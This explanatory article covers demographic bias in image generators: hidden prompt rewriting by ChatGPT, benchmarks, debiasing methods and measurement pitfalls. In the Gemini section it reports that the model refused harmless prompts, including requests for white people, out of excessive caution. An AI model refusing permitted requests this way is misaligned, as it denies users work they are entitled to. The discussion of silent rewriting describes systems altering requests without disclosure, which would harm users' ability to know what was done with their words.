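Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of ideal behaviour. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of requests correctly. The deployed version captured only a small part of the possible improvement. Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points, and the best second model would have added another 13.1, but OpenAI left it out to avoid extra delay and complexity.

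Better prompts don't guarantee more varied pictures. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, DALL·E 3 drew the same gender in all 20 pictures for most of the prompts about individuals. According to a footnote, OpenAI reached DALL·E 3 through a tool call, so a chat model probably wrote the prompts it received. If that model had chosen men and women equally often and DALL·E 3 had followed it, 20 matching pictures would have occurred for about two prompts in a million. OpenAI may have changed the chat model's instructions by then, or one of the two models may often have ignored what it received, but the published figures can't show which.

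### Potato kings and other bad rewrites

OpenAI uses the term "over-grounding" for rewrites that add attributes where they don't belong. In one example, a prompt for a kingdom of potatoes describes tiny potato kings on thrones, overlooking farms and villages. Another prompt adds a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens. The rewriting step was supposed to vary the people in a picture, but here it added people to a scene that didn't need any. OpenAI had this problem mainly with early versions. The instructions that The Decoder printed include the line "Adjust only human descriptions."

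Detection can also miss prompts. OpenAI found that a prompt about two bank employees holding signs that read "we the people" could get past the step that adds diversity.

Even a correct addition can change the meaning of a prompt, as when the word "Japanese" altered the park behind an elderly man. Rewriting can also remove information. To prevent pictures of real people, ChatGPT replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player", which doesn't specify his race, and Nelson Mandela with "a well-respected elderly black politician", which does. OpenAI gives these as cases where an early version of DALL·E 3 could produce a public figure even though the final prompt didn't name one. A vaguer prompt can therefore still produce the person, because the famous face may be the model's default for the description that replaces the name.

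OpenAI also warns that rewrites may carry biases of their own, as some of Park and colleagues' expanded prompts did.

### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of automatic diversification happened at Google. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using a model called Imagen 2. About three weeks later, on a Thursday, it paused Gemini's ability to draw people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. The pictures had gone viral that week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

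Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for. He named two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases that clearly shouldn't have one. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

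Raghavan doesn't explain what the tuning involved, so it's unclear whether Gemini rewrote prompts, as ChatGPT did, or whether Google had changed the image model. Either way, one would expect these historical errors from a system that treats every unstated attribute as open. Neither "a Viking" nor "a firefighter" contains a word for race, so a program that only looks for such words will treat the two prompts alike, although "Viking" implies a time and place that make some races much more likely than others. To distinguish the prompts, the system needs historical information, either its own or from another model.

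The excessive caution made this worse. When a system misreads the context, the obvious remedy is to state the attribute, but users who asked for white people could get a refusal. Specific prompts therefore failed whether the detail was implied or stated.

Google first switched off images of people. Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before they returned, but didn't describe a new rule for deciding when to diversify. When Balestrio gave plain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in January 2026, it drew almost only white people, which suggests the newer model doesn't diversify race much. But the model may not have received the same instructions as the chatbot, so the test can't show whether Google removed the 2024 tuning.

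### Testing for ahistorical pictures

A year after the Gemini episode, OpenAI published a test for this kind of error. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers", in which the context determines people's demographics without stating them. The pictures matched the expected demographics in 92% of cases for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation.

The difference grows when a user requests several pictures. If errors were independent, at least one of four pictures would be wrong 28% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 11% of the time with 4o. OpenAI concludes that 4o saturates the test, meaning there is little room left to improve.

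A model that drew white men for every prompt would score very well on the founding fathers, so that score is only useful alongside a measure of variety. 4o did better on both measures, since it also drew a wider mix of races for vague prompts. A model can therefore match the historical context when a prompt has one and still draw a variety of people when it doesn't.

However, the test covers only easy cases. OpenAI chose contexts it considers demographically uniform, so every prompt has one expected answer. A busy medieval port would be harder, because a realistic image would show some variety but not an even mix. Another of OpenAI's prompts, "a stereotypical Indian person", tests whether the model will reproduce a stereotype on request, which has little to do with history. OpenAI also excluded prompts that state demographic attributes, because it expects the model to follow those even if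 the result is historically wrong, as with a request for a Black Viking.

Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the OpenAI card for version 2.5 repeats the test.

### The dispute over hidden rewriting

Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, objects mainly to the secrecy of prompt rewriting. He compares hidden rewriting to a shadow ban, where a social network lets people post but hides their posts from others. In both cases, users think the system is acting on their words when it isn't. Salvaggio accepts that many rewrites are harmless or helpful, such as those that save users from writing long prompts. He wants companies to disclose when they rewrite, use hidden rewriting sparingly and give independent researchers access.

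Companies have one good reason to keep their rewriting rules secret, because people trying to produce abusive images will find it harder to get around rules they can't see. This doesn't apply to rules that add demographic details, such as a firefighter's gender, because a user who evades one only gets the firefighter they wanted. Disclosing these additions would do a company little harm beyond prompting some awkward questions about the demographic mix it chose.

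Disclosure wouldn't satisfy everyone, because some people want the generator to use their own words. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one developer accepts rewriting for safety but objects to the complexity it adds, noting that photographers often improve a picture by taking things out. Another asks for a way to turn rewriting off. Their complaint is strongest when the prompt was already complete. When somebody types only "a doctor", the generator has to give the doctor a gender anyway, and without rewriting, the training data determines which.

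Critics also doubt that rewriting makes these systems fairer. Offert and Phan write that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls it a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, though she also says it made the results less biased. Both points are right. Somebody who sees a varied set of firefighters benefits whether the variety comes from the generator or the prompt. Rewriting also answers part of Smith and colleagues' objection to demographic prompts, because the company does the work instead of the user. But the model's default returns whenever someone uses it without the rewriting step. Adding a race and a gender also leaves other stereotypes in place. Salvaggio asks what a company achieves by replacing a white man in a lab coat with a Black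 woman in a lab coat. Viewers do see that she can be a doctor, but the picture still repeats a cliché about what doctors wear.

Hidden rewriting also makes bias harder to study. A researcher who sees varied pictures can't tell whether the generator has become less biased or a language model is rewriting the prompts to compensate. When New Scientist asked for access to DALL·E 2 to run its own tests, OpenAI refused.

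In response to concerns about control, OpenAI says users can override the defaults by stating attributes or changing their personalisation settings. This is reasonable if the system follows such requests, but Gemini's refusals in 2024 show that systems don't always do so.

### What users can see in 2026

Rewriting is now a common feature of image services, and companies are more open about it than OpenAI was in 2022. Their documentation for developers describes several arrangements:

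| Service | When it rewrites | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image tool in the Responses API | Automatically | The rewritten prompt |
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft Azure (retired in March 2026) | Always, with no off switch | The rewritten prompt |
| Google's Imagen 4 on Vertex AI | By default, but developers can turn it off | The rewritten prompt, if the original had fewer than 30 words |
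| Venice | Only on request | The rewritten prompt |

OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says that a chat model revises the prompt "for improved performance". In the guide's example, the user asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. A developer who meant the cat to wear the scarf could find the mistake by reading the revised prompt. OpenAI also offers a separate Image API for making a picture from a single prompt, but describes revised prompts only for requests that go through the chat model. xAI's *Image generation* makes a similar distinction, directing developers who already have an exact prompt to call the image generator without the chat model.

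In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, rewriting expands a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline to more than 80 words, adding a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. An earlier Microsoft guide, *Learn how to work with the DALL-E models*, lists reducing bias among the purposes of rewriting. OpenAI's current guide mentions only performance, so it's unclear whether the company's chat models still add demographic attributes on purpose.

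According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers receive the rewritten prompt only if their original was under 30 words, so those who write longer prompts can't check what changed. They can switch the rewriter off, but Google warns that the images may be worse and match the prompt less well. Venice avoids both problems by leaving prompts alone unless the developer asks for an enhanced version, which it returns with the image.

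Researchers who can see the rewritten prompts can separate the two factors in the formula at the start of this section. If "a mover" becomes "a male mover" in 90 of 100 requests, the skew toward men comes from the language model. If the rewritten prompts stay neutral and 90 of the 100 pictures show men, it comes from the image generator. This test takes many requests because a single rewritten prompt doesn't show how often each gender is added.

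These options are for developers. People who use a chat app see the rewritten prompt only if the app displays it. Some rewriting changes the request itself rather than just adding detail. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn requests for prohibited images into safe ones. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke them before filtering, compared with 22.0% from the standard mode. OpenAI's safety document doesn't mention telling users when the system changes their request like this.

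## Hidden assumptions in language-model text encoders, and attempts to remove them

Some newer diffusion models replace older text encoders such as CLIP with a language model, whose internal vectors for the prompt go straight to the image generator. This leaves no rewritten prompt to check. If the vectors already favour a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender, the assumption is present before image generation begins.

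Qwen-Image works this way, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025):

1. The program places the user's prompt after a system prompt that begins "Describe the image by detailing the color, quantity, text, shape, size, texture".
2. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that stays unchanged while the image generator trains, processes the whole text.
3. The program takes the vectors from the language model's last layer, one for each word or part of a word, and gives them to the network that removes the noise.

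Qwen2.5-VL could write a description, but the program doesn't use it to do so. The system prompt still has an effect because this kind of model computes each word's vector from all the text before it. "Mover" therefore gets a slightly different vector after an instruction about colour and texture, even if the program then discards the instruction's own vectors. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image models, describes a test that discards them. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with a newer language model.

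Park and colleagues print the system prompts of four such models. SANA 1.5's prompt calls for an "Enhanced prompt" and gives examples, including one that describes a sleeping cat as small, fluffy and white. FLUX.2's calls for structured responses "without speculation". None of the four includes an instruction to choose a person's gender, age or ethnicity.

### Models with and without a language model

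Park and colleagues compared these four models (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four that use older encoders. The models with language-model encoders had higher average bias scores at every level of detail in the benchmark. With labels from the VLM InternVL3, SANA scored 0.862 and Qwen-Image 0.867, while the models with older encoders scored between 0.806 and 0.842.

The ranking depends partly on which judge labels the images. When GPT-4o labelled them, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.886, above SANA (0.859) but below Qwen-Image (0.897).

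The two groups also differ in training data, size and tuning, any of which could affect the scores. Rassin and colleagues found that newer models tended to produce less variety than their predecessors, even among models with older encoders. A better test would train the same generator twice and change only the encoder. *i1* compares encoders within one training recipe, but it measures qualities such as prompt following and text rendering, not who appears in the pictures.

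### What the system prompt contributes

To isolate the system prompt, Park and colleagues removed it and looked for changes in the text vectors. For each occupation they calculated

B = cos(m, o) − cos(f, o)

where o is the occupation's vector, m is the average vector of words such as "man" and "his", and f is the average for words such as "woman" and "hers". A positive B means that the occupation is closer to the male words. Removing the system prompt moved B closer to zero on average. The mean similarities were 0.712 to the male words and 0.682 to the female ones with the system prompt, and 0.705 and 0.692 without it, so the gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.013.

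They then had the language model write out text from neutral prompts to examine what its vectors might contain. The text often included gendered words with the system prompt, and far fewer without it. SANA's system prompt includes an instruction to write a detailed description, so removing it probably reduces descriptive words of every kind, which may explain part of the drop.

The demographics in the decoded text agreed with those in the images 64% of the time. The paper does not report how often they would agree by chance, so this figure is hard to interpret. If the text and the images each showed men 80% of the time but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on gender in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement would be lower for attributes with more categories, such as ethnicity. Park and colleagues caution that the decoded text is a diagnostic tool and not necessarily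 what the generator receives.

Removing the system prompt had little effect on bias in the generated images, which are the most direct test. For plain occupations, with InternVL3 as the judge, SANA's bias score fell from 0.845 to 0.832 and Qwen-Image's from 0.848 to 0.844. The four models with older encoders averaged 0.793 on the same prompts, so the change closed only about a sixth of the gap. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as associations within the language model or the data used to train the generator.

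The evidence that the language model introduces bias is stronger when it writes an actual prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compared images from original and revised prompts on models with no rewriting step of their own, and found that the revisions caused stereotyping.

Removing the system prompt might be an easy, if small, improvement, though Park and colleagues worry that it could weaken prompt following. The loss may be slight. In *i1*, adding Qwen-Image's system prompt to two other language-model encoders raised their prompt-following scores on DPG by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, from about 82.

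### FairPro

Instead of removing the system prompt, Park and colleagues propose a method called FairPro, which writes a new one for each request. It uses the language model already inside the image model and needs no further training:

1. The program gives the language model the user's prompt and asks what stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity the original system prompt might lead to.
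2. In the same response, the language model writes a new system prompt that addresses these problems. The aim is to vary only what the user left open, so "a female data engineer" should stay female while her age and ethnicity can change.
3. The encoder reads the user's original words under the new system prompt, and the generator makes the picture as usual.

FairPro lowered the bias score for every attribute in both models:

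| | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, no system prompt | Qwen-Image, FairPro | SANA 1.5, default | SANA 1.5, no system prompt | SANA 1.5, FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| Age | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| Appearance | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.745 |
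| Average | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

The pictures were still far from balanced. If every prompt had the same gender split and nobody fell into the third gender category, Qwen-Image's improvement from 0.925 to 0.816 would correspond to a shift from 95:5 to about 87:13. FairPro helped less on TIBET, a benchmark by other researchers, where it reduced Qwen-Image's average from 0.847 to 0.821 and SANA's from 0.823 to 0.777.

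FairPro barely reduced general prompt following. On GenEval, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.877 to 0.874 and SANA's from 0.785 to 0.784. But GenEval focuses on objects, so these scores mainly show that FairPro doesn't harm unrelated images. On the plain occupation prompts, the CLIP score for how well images matched the text stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA. The extra call to the language model takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to Qwen-Image's time of about 35 seconds per image and 23% to SANA's time of about seven seconds.

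Park and colleagues also tested simpler versions of FairPro on the plain occupations. A fixed fairness instruction, written without the user's prompt or any analysis of likely stereotypes, worsened the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. The full method lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, respectively. FairPro's benefit therefore seems to depend on analysing each request rather than on a general instruction to be fair.

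### Phrases such as "irrespective of gender"

Researchers tried general appeals long before image models had system prompts. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to prompts for three early models. Its score is the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by the total, so 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender.

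When CLIP labelled the images of people at work, the phrase about gender lowered the score in all three models. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.71 in Stable Diffusion, from 0.68 to 0.43 in minDALL·E, and from 0.90 to 0.80 in DALL·E-mini. Irrelevant phrases also changed the results. In DALL·E-mini, "if compassion is the basis of morality" lowered the score to 0.71, a bigger improvement than the phrase about gender produced. The models may have been reacting partly to the presence of extra words rather than to their meaning.

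The phrase could also overcorrect. For example, it led Stable Diffusion to draw more women than men as police officers. Human annotators judged an average of 8.5 of Stable Diffusion's nine pictures per profession to be good with the plain prompt, but only three with the phrase about gender. Bansal and colleagues say they are not presenting these phrases as an effective way to reduce bias. The phrase "avoiding stereotypical styles" caused a similar problem in some later models, which replaced separate designs for men and women with a single fixed one.

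### Naming the stereotype

Dai and colleagues tested whether it helps to know which stereotype a prompt is likely to produce. They compared two methods on Qwen-Image, using the neutral prompts from their 1,831 scenes.

In the first, prompt rewriting, the language model Qwen3-VL edits the prompt to make the image less stereotypical while preserving the subject and scene. The other method, embedding steering, leaves the prompt alone and changes its vectors:

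e′ = e + α · [Enc(tₐ) − Enc(tₛ)]

Here e is the encoded neutral prompt, tₛ is a text that shows the stereotype, tₐ is a text that contradicts it, and Enc is the text encoder. For "a mover helping with relocation", "a mover" could become "a man mover" in tₛ and "a woman mover" in tₐ. Subtracting one encoded text from the other removes much of what they share and leaves a direction from "man" towards "woman". α sets how far to move in that direction, and was 2 in the main test.

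Both methods were tested with the exact stereotype recorded for the scene and with one that a search program retrieved from the benchmark's collection. The search found the right stereotype for 40% of prompts. Rewriting was also tested without any stereotype information.

A method could lower the stereotype score simply by drawing something else, so Dai and colleagues combined bias and prompt following in one score:

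S = 100 × the average of Yᵢ(1 − bᵢ/5)

For image i, Yᵢ is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is its stereotype score from 0 to 5. A matching image with a stereotype score of 2 gets 60 points, and an image that doesn't match gets 0. Qwen3-VL assigned both Yᵢ and bᵢ.

| Method | Stereotype information | Stereotype score | Images matching the prompt | S | Change in S |
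|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 | |
| Rewriting | None | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 | −0.8 |
| Rewriting | Retrieved | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 | +2.9 |
| Rewriting | Exact | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 | +8.6 |
| Steering with two full prompts | Retrieved | 2.58 | 65.7% | 27.9 | +0.5 |
| Steering with two full prompts | Exact | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 | +9.5 |

When the rewriter wasn't told the stereotype, the pictures were somewhat less stereotypical but left out the scene more often. The resulting change of −0.8 was not statistically significant. For the mover, this rewriter added details such as work clothes and didn't mention gender. When told the exact stereotype, it returned "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender", much like the phrases from 2022. Steering with the exact stereotype scored slightly higher than rewriting, but its pictures matched the prompt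 less often.

Retrieved stereotypes helped only when the search found the right one. When Dai and colleagues removed each scene's own stereotype from the collection, as would happen with a prompt the collection didn't cover, S fell by 1.2 for rewriting and by more for every form of steering. For example, the recorded stereotype for a long-serving army commander contrasts intimidating with kind, but the search returned one that contrasts smart clothes with scruffy ones.

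Steering with longer scene descriptions written by a language model shows why S includes the match to the prompt. The stereotype score dropped to 1.01, but even with the exact stereotype, only 23% of the images still matched the prompt, so S fell by 12.6 points.

These gains depend on which model scores the images. Qwen3-VL had both written the new prompts and scored the images, so Dai and colleagues had InternVL3 rescore the stereotypes in 297 of the scenes, keeping Qwen3-VL's judgements of whether the images matched the prompt. InternVL3's scores also showed less stereotyping after each of the four methods tested, all of which used the exact stereotype. Rewriting lowered the average stereotype score from 1.65 to 1.42. But with these scores, none of the methods significantly improved S. Rewriting lowered it by 1.9 points and steering with two full prompts lowered it by 2.5, whereas Qwen3-VL's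 scores for the same images gave gains of 6.1 and 13.5.

One reason is that InternVL3 gave the original images low stereotype scores, leaving little room to reduce them, so S mostly reflected the loss in prompt following. InternVL3's scores also matched human ratings less closely than Qwen3-VL's did, so its result isn't necessarily more accurate. The evidence that stereotyping fell is stronger than the evidence that the reduction is worth the loss in prompt following.

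### Replacing one default with another

Another limitation is that S is higher when pictures contradict the stereotype, whether or not they vary. If steering turned every mover into a woman and preserved the scene, S could reach 100, even though the new default would be just as rigid as the old one. This is a real risk when steering in a fixed direction.

*EquiSteer* (2026) describes a method that steers images towards a chosen attribute, such as male or female, so it could be used to produce a mix. For a neutral prompt, it removes existing gender signals from the layers that connect the text to the image, then adds a signal for the target. It doesn't intervene when the prompt already states the attribute. Across four models, including SANA, the method reduced the average gap between groups by up to 87%. The developer has to choose the attribute in advance, so the method doesn't need to detect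 which stereotype a prompt may produce.

Rewriting can also replace one default with another. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) retrieves entries from a collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures, which GPT-4o uses to revise a prompt until it approves the result. The paper reports less bias on most of the eight generators tested, but worse results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro. This looks more promising than the small gain from retrieval in Dai and colleagues' test, but some of the improvement may come from pooling images from different prompts. In one comparison using Stable Diffusion, bias in the pooled images fell by 0.13 for race and 0.07 for gender, while the average bias within each prompt hardly changed for race and rose by 0.01 for gender. Someone who kept asking for the same occupation would therefore have seen little improvement.

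### Why FairPro worked when uninformed rewriting did not

FairPro doesn't receive a list of stereotypes either, yet it reduced bias, whereas the uninformed rewriter failed to raise S. The two tests define success differently. Park and colleagues measure how far the people pictured are from an even mix, and report prompt following separately. Dai and colleagues combine bias and prompt following in S, so their rewriter could lower the stereotype score from 3.39 to 3.01 without raising S.

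The prompts and attributes also differ. FairPro's main tests use occupations and the same four demographic attributes, and a language model can easily infer that "a botanist" doesn't specify any of them. The scenes of Dai and colleagues cover a much wider range of stereotypes, but include only stereotypes that Qwen-Image already tended towards.

Changing the system prompt may nevertheless work better than changing the user's prompt. Park and colleagues tested a version of FairPro that rewrote the user's prompt but kept the default system prompt. It lowered Qwen-Image's bias score only from 0.859 to 0.850, and raised SANA's from 0.857 to 0.862. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies diverse settings but not diverse people. Uninformed rewriting of the user's prompt therefore had little effect in either study. Testing FairPro on Dai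 and colleagues' scenes would show whether its advantage extends beyond occupations and a few demographic attributes, but neither study did this.

### Whether people prefer the corrected pictures

People won't necessarily like images that have a lower bias score. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested this with 100 short prompts about nationalities, occupations and character traits. DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and a Stability AI model each made four images per prompt. GPT-4o checked the images against a list of possible stereotypes, covering clothing, background, objects, gender and other features. The bias score, from 0 to 1, was the share of listed items that showed a stereotype.

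GPT-4o also wrote more detailed prompts to avoid the stereotypes. It changed "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" to a prompt for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. The score fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for character traits. The researchers manually checked 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88% of GPT-4o's labels.

However, the person pictured often stayed the same. A musician was still a Black man with a guitar, but now at a public concert. Dietitians were still all women, and furious people were still all men. The score can fall far without a change in gender or race because those are only two of the nine items on the list for occupations. The new pictures could also stop matching the prompt, as happened with "a photo of a felon".

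Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people in the United States and showed each of them nine pairs of image sets, with one set in each pair from the original prompt and the other from the revised prompt. Participants preferred the revised set in 72 of the 153 comparisons and the original in 66, and were undecided in 15. This difference is too small to be good evidence of a general preference. Many participants said they valued diversity, but some still found the familiar picture a better match for the words. One said a beard and certain clothes would be enough for them to accept that a picture showed a Bangladeshi person. Another found that pictures of light-skinned women with Western features matched their idea of "a beautiful person", but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

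## Why measurements of the same bias disagree

Telling a language model which stereotype to avoid raised Qwen-Image's combined score when Qwen3-VL judged the images, but not when InternVL3 did. Besides the judge, a bias score depends on the prompts, the number of images, the mix of people that counts as unbiased, and the formula that turns the judge's labels into a number. Two accurate studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

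### Two descriptions of DALL·E 3

OpenAI has published an example. In its 2023 system card, it described the people in DALL·E 3's images as disproportionately white, female and young. In its 2025 addendum, it reported that DALL·E 3 drew men in 86% of images of individuals. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

| | 2023 system card | 2025 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Whatever the alpha users asked for | Test prompts that leave gender open |
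| Weight of each request | Popular subjects count more | 20 images for every prompt |
| Images of several people | Pooled with portraits, each counting once per attribute | Reported separately (61% men) |
| Model | Early prototype | Later version, reached through a chat model |
| Prompt rewriting | Before OpenAI tuned it for diversity | Not described |

The difference in requests could by itself explain the disagreement. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 user requests ask for a woman, 100 ask for a man and 300 leave gender open. If the model follows every explicit request and draws men for 86% of the open ones, 64% of the people it draws will be women.

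However, Wan and Chang's 2024 prompts also didn't specify gender, and DALL·E 3 still drew mostly women in their portraits of one person, so the kind of request probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Changes to the model or to ChatGPT's rewriting may also have mattered, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates these effects.

### The same subject in another scene

Many studies use a short template such as "a photo of a mover" and treat the result as the model's default for movers. Dai and colleagues tested this assumption with Stable Diffusion 3. For each of 246 subjects that a model can draw alone, they compared the original scene with a template and with a second scene. The judge could identify one of the two contrasted attributes in 33.3% of images from the original scenes, 24.5% from the templates and 19.6% from the second scenes.

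The direction of the default changed as well. The mean squared difference between a subject's lean in the original scene and its lean in the template was 0.198, about twice the 0.095 from random shuffling. Some original scenes contained a cue for one side, which explains part of the difference. But for the 86 subjects without such a cue in their original scene, it was still 0.167, against 0.097 with shuffling. A template therefore can't substitute for the scenes people request.

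Small changes in wording can change the measured gender split even when the prompt doesn't describe a scene. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" and "a person", and found markedly different gender splits. In Balestrio's similar test, GPT Image 1.5 produced between 27.5% and 99.2% men, depending on the wording.

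### Photos, storyboards and comics

The format of the picture is part of the prompt too. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 140 prompts about two people, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt left open which person had a trait or did something, such as whether a truck driver or an optometrist failed to help. Six models generated each situation as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labelled each image as biased, counter-biased or neutral, depending on which person it showed in the role.

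For the four proprietary models, 25.9% of the photos were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Korean prompts produced biased images more often than English ones, by 7.2 points on average.

Asking for a comic instead of a photo may simply make the model more likely to show either the stereotype or its opposite. Averaged over the published results for the four models and two languages, about 62% of photos were neutral, compared with only 18% of comics. The counter-stereotyped share must therefore have risen too, from about 12% to 38%. Among non-neutral images, the stereotyped share fell from roughly 69% to 54%. Comics are therefore much more biased than photos if the score counts stereotyped images, but less biased if it compares stereotyped images with counter-stereotyped ones.

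The labels also miss part of what a comic conveys, because a count of who failed to help leaves out why they failed. When the truck driver failed, the story tended to show confusion or incompetence, whereas the optometrist's failure was explained by a busy schedule.

The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced almost no biased images in any format. Park, Min and colleagues attribute this to weak prompt following, since 93.6% of the open models' images were neutral.

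### The number of images

A model that draws men and women equally often will produce exactly five of each in ten images only about one time in four. On average, the share of men will be 12 points away from 50%. More images reduce the error, but slowly:

| Images per prompt | Average distance from 50% | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 points | ±31 points |
| 20 | 8.8 points | ±22 points |
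| 100 | 4.0 points | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±3 points |

*Newer Is Not Fairer* used 100 images for each combination of occupation and model. In 16 of its 80 combinations, the result was too close to 50% to tell which gender the model favoured.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't fully solve this problem. Errors in the share of men cancel out, because some prompts produce too many men by chance and others too few. But a score that measures distance from an even split counts both kinds of error as bias. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is all one gender, a perfectly balanced model scores 0.25 on average with ten images per prompt and 0.08 with 100. This inflation matters less for a heavily skewed model, but such scores aren't directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of images per prompt.

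Choosing the most biased prompts also exaggerates the measured bias, because some of them looked biased only by chance. When Dai and colleagues made new images for a sample of the scenes they had selected, the average lean towards the stereotype fell from 1.73 to 1.20. The leans from two single seeds had a correlation of 0.62, and Dai and colleagues estimate the reliability of a three-seed average at 0.83, where 1 would be perfectly repeatable.

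### What the judge may answer

Two judges can look at identical images and report quite different defaults. These are the labels that two VLMs gave to Qwen-Image's pictures from neutral prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench:

| Label | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| Opposite attribute | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 42.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the images count as stereotyped when Qwen3-VL is the judge, but not when GPT-5.4 is. Across the whole benchmark, the two judges agreed on 77% of images and chose opposite attributes for only 0.8%. In most disagreements, Qwen3-VL assigned an attribute and GPT-5.4 answered "neither". If "neither" is left out, the stereotype's share is 91% with both judges. They agree on the direction of the bias but differ in how much visual evidence they require before assigning an attribute.

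Some judges have no "neither" option. *BiasConnect* (2025), a method for studying how biases interact, first checks that the image contains a person and then uses the question "What is the gender (male, female) of the person?" Results from Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, show why this can be a problem. They used Gemini to make images of workers in 15 occupations, with the faces hidden or missing, and a person removed any image with visible signs of gender. Four VLMs then answered two kinds of question.

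When asked what the person was doing, three of the four VLMs almost never mentioned a gender. When told to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly chose "male", even for many jobs that women usually do. They labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers as men, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. One VLM wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but still labelled the florist as a man.

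The VLMs were accurate when gender was clear, so the effect of forced guesses on a bias score depends on how many images are ambiguous. Suppose that 80 of 100 generated hairdressers are clearly women and 20 are facing away. A VLM that must choose a gender, and guesses "male" for 90% of the unclear images, will count 18 men, while one that can answer "cannot tell" will count none. The forced choice makes the image generator's default to women look weaker than it is in the clear images. For builders, it would make the default to men look stronger by adding men to a set that was already mostly male.

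### Agreement between judges

Scores on a scale are harder to compare than labels. On the same 2,673 images, Qwen3-VL gave stereotype prompts an average of 4.11 out of 5 and InternVL3 gave them 2.32. InternVL3 also gave the stereotype and anti-stereotype versions of a scene the same score in 39.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% for Qwen3-VL. The rankings differed less than the scores, as both judges ranked GPT Image 2 as the most stereotyped of four image models and Qwen-Image as the second.

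VLMs can agree with each other and still give different answers from people. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and VLMs which of two images gave stronger evidence of a value. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 between the VLMs and 0.30 between the human annotators. Kappa with the human majority was 0.30 for the best VLM and 0.12–0.14 for the other two. The main difference was that the human majority considered the images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the VLM majority did so in five.

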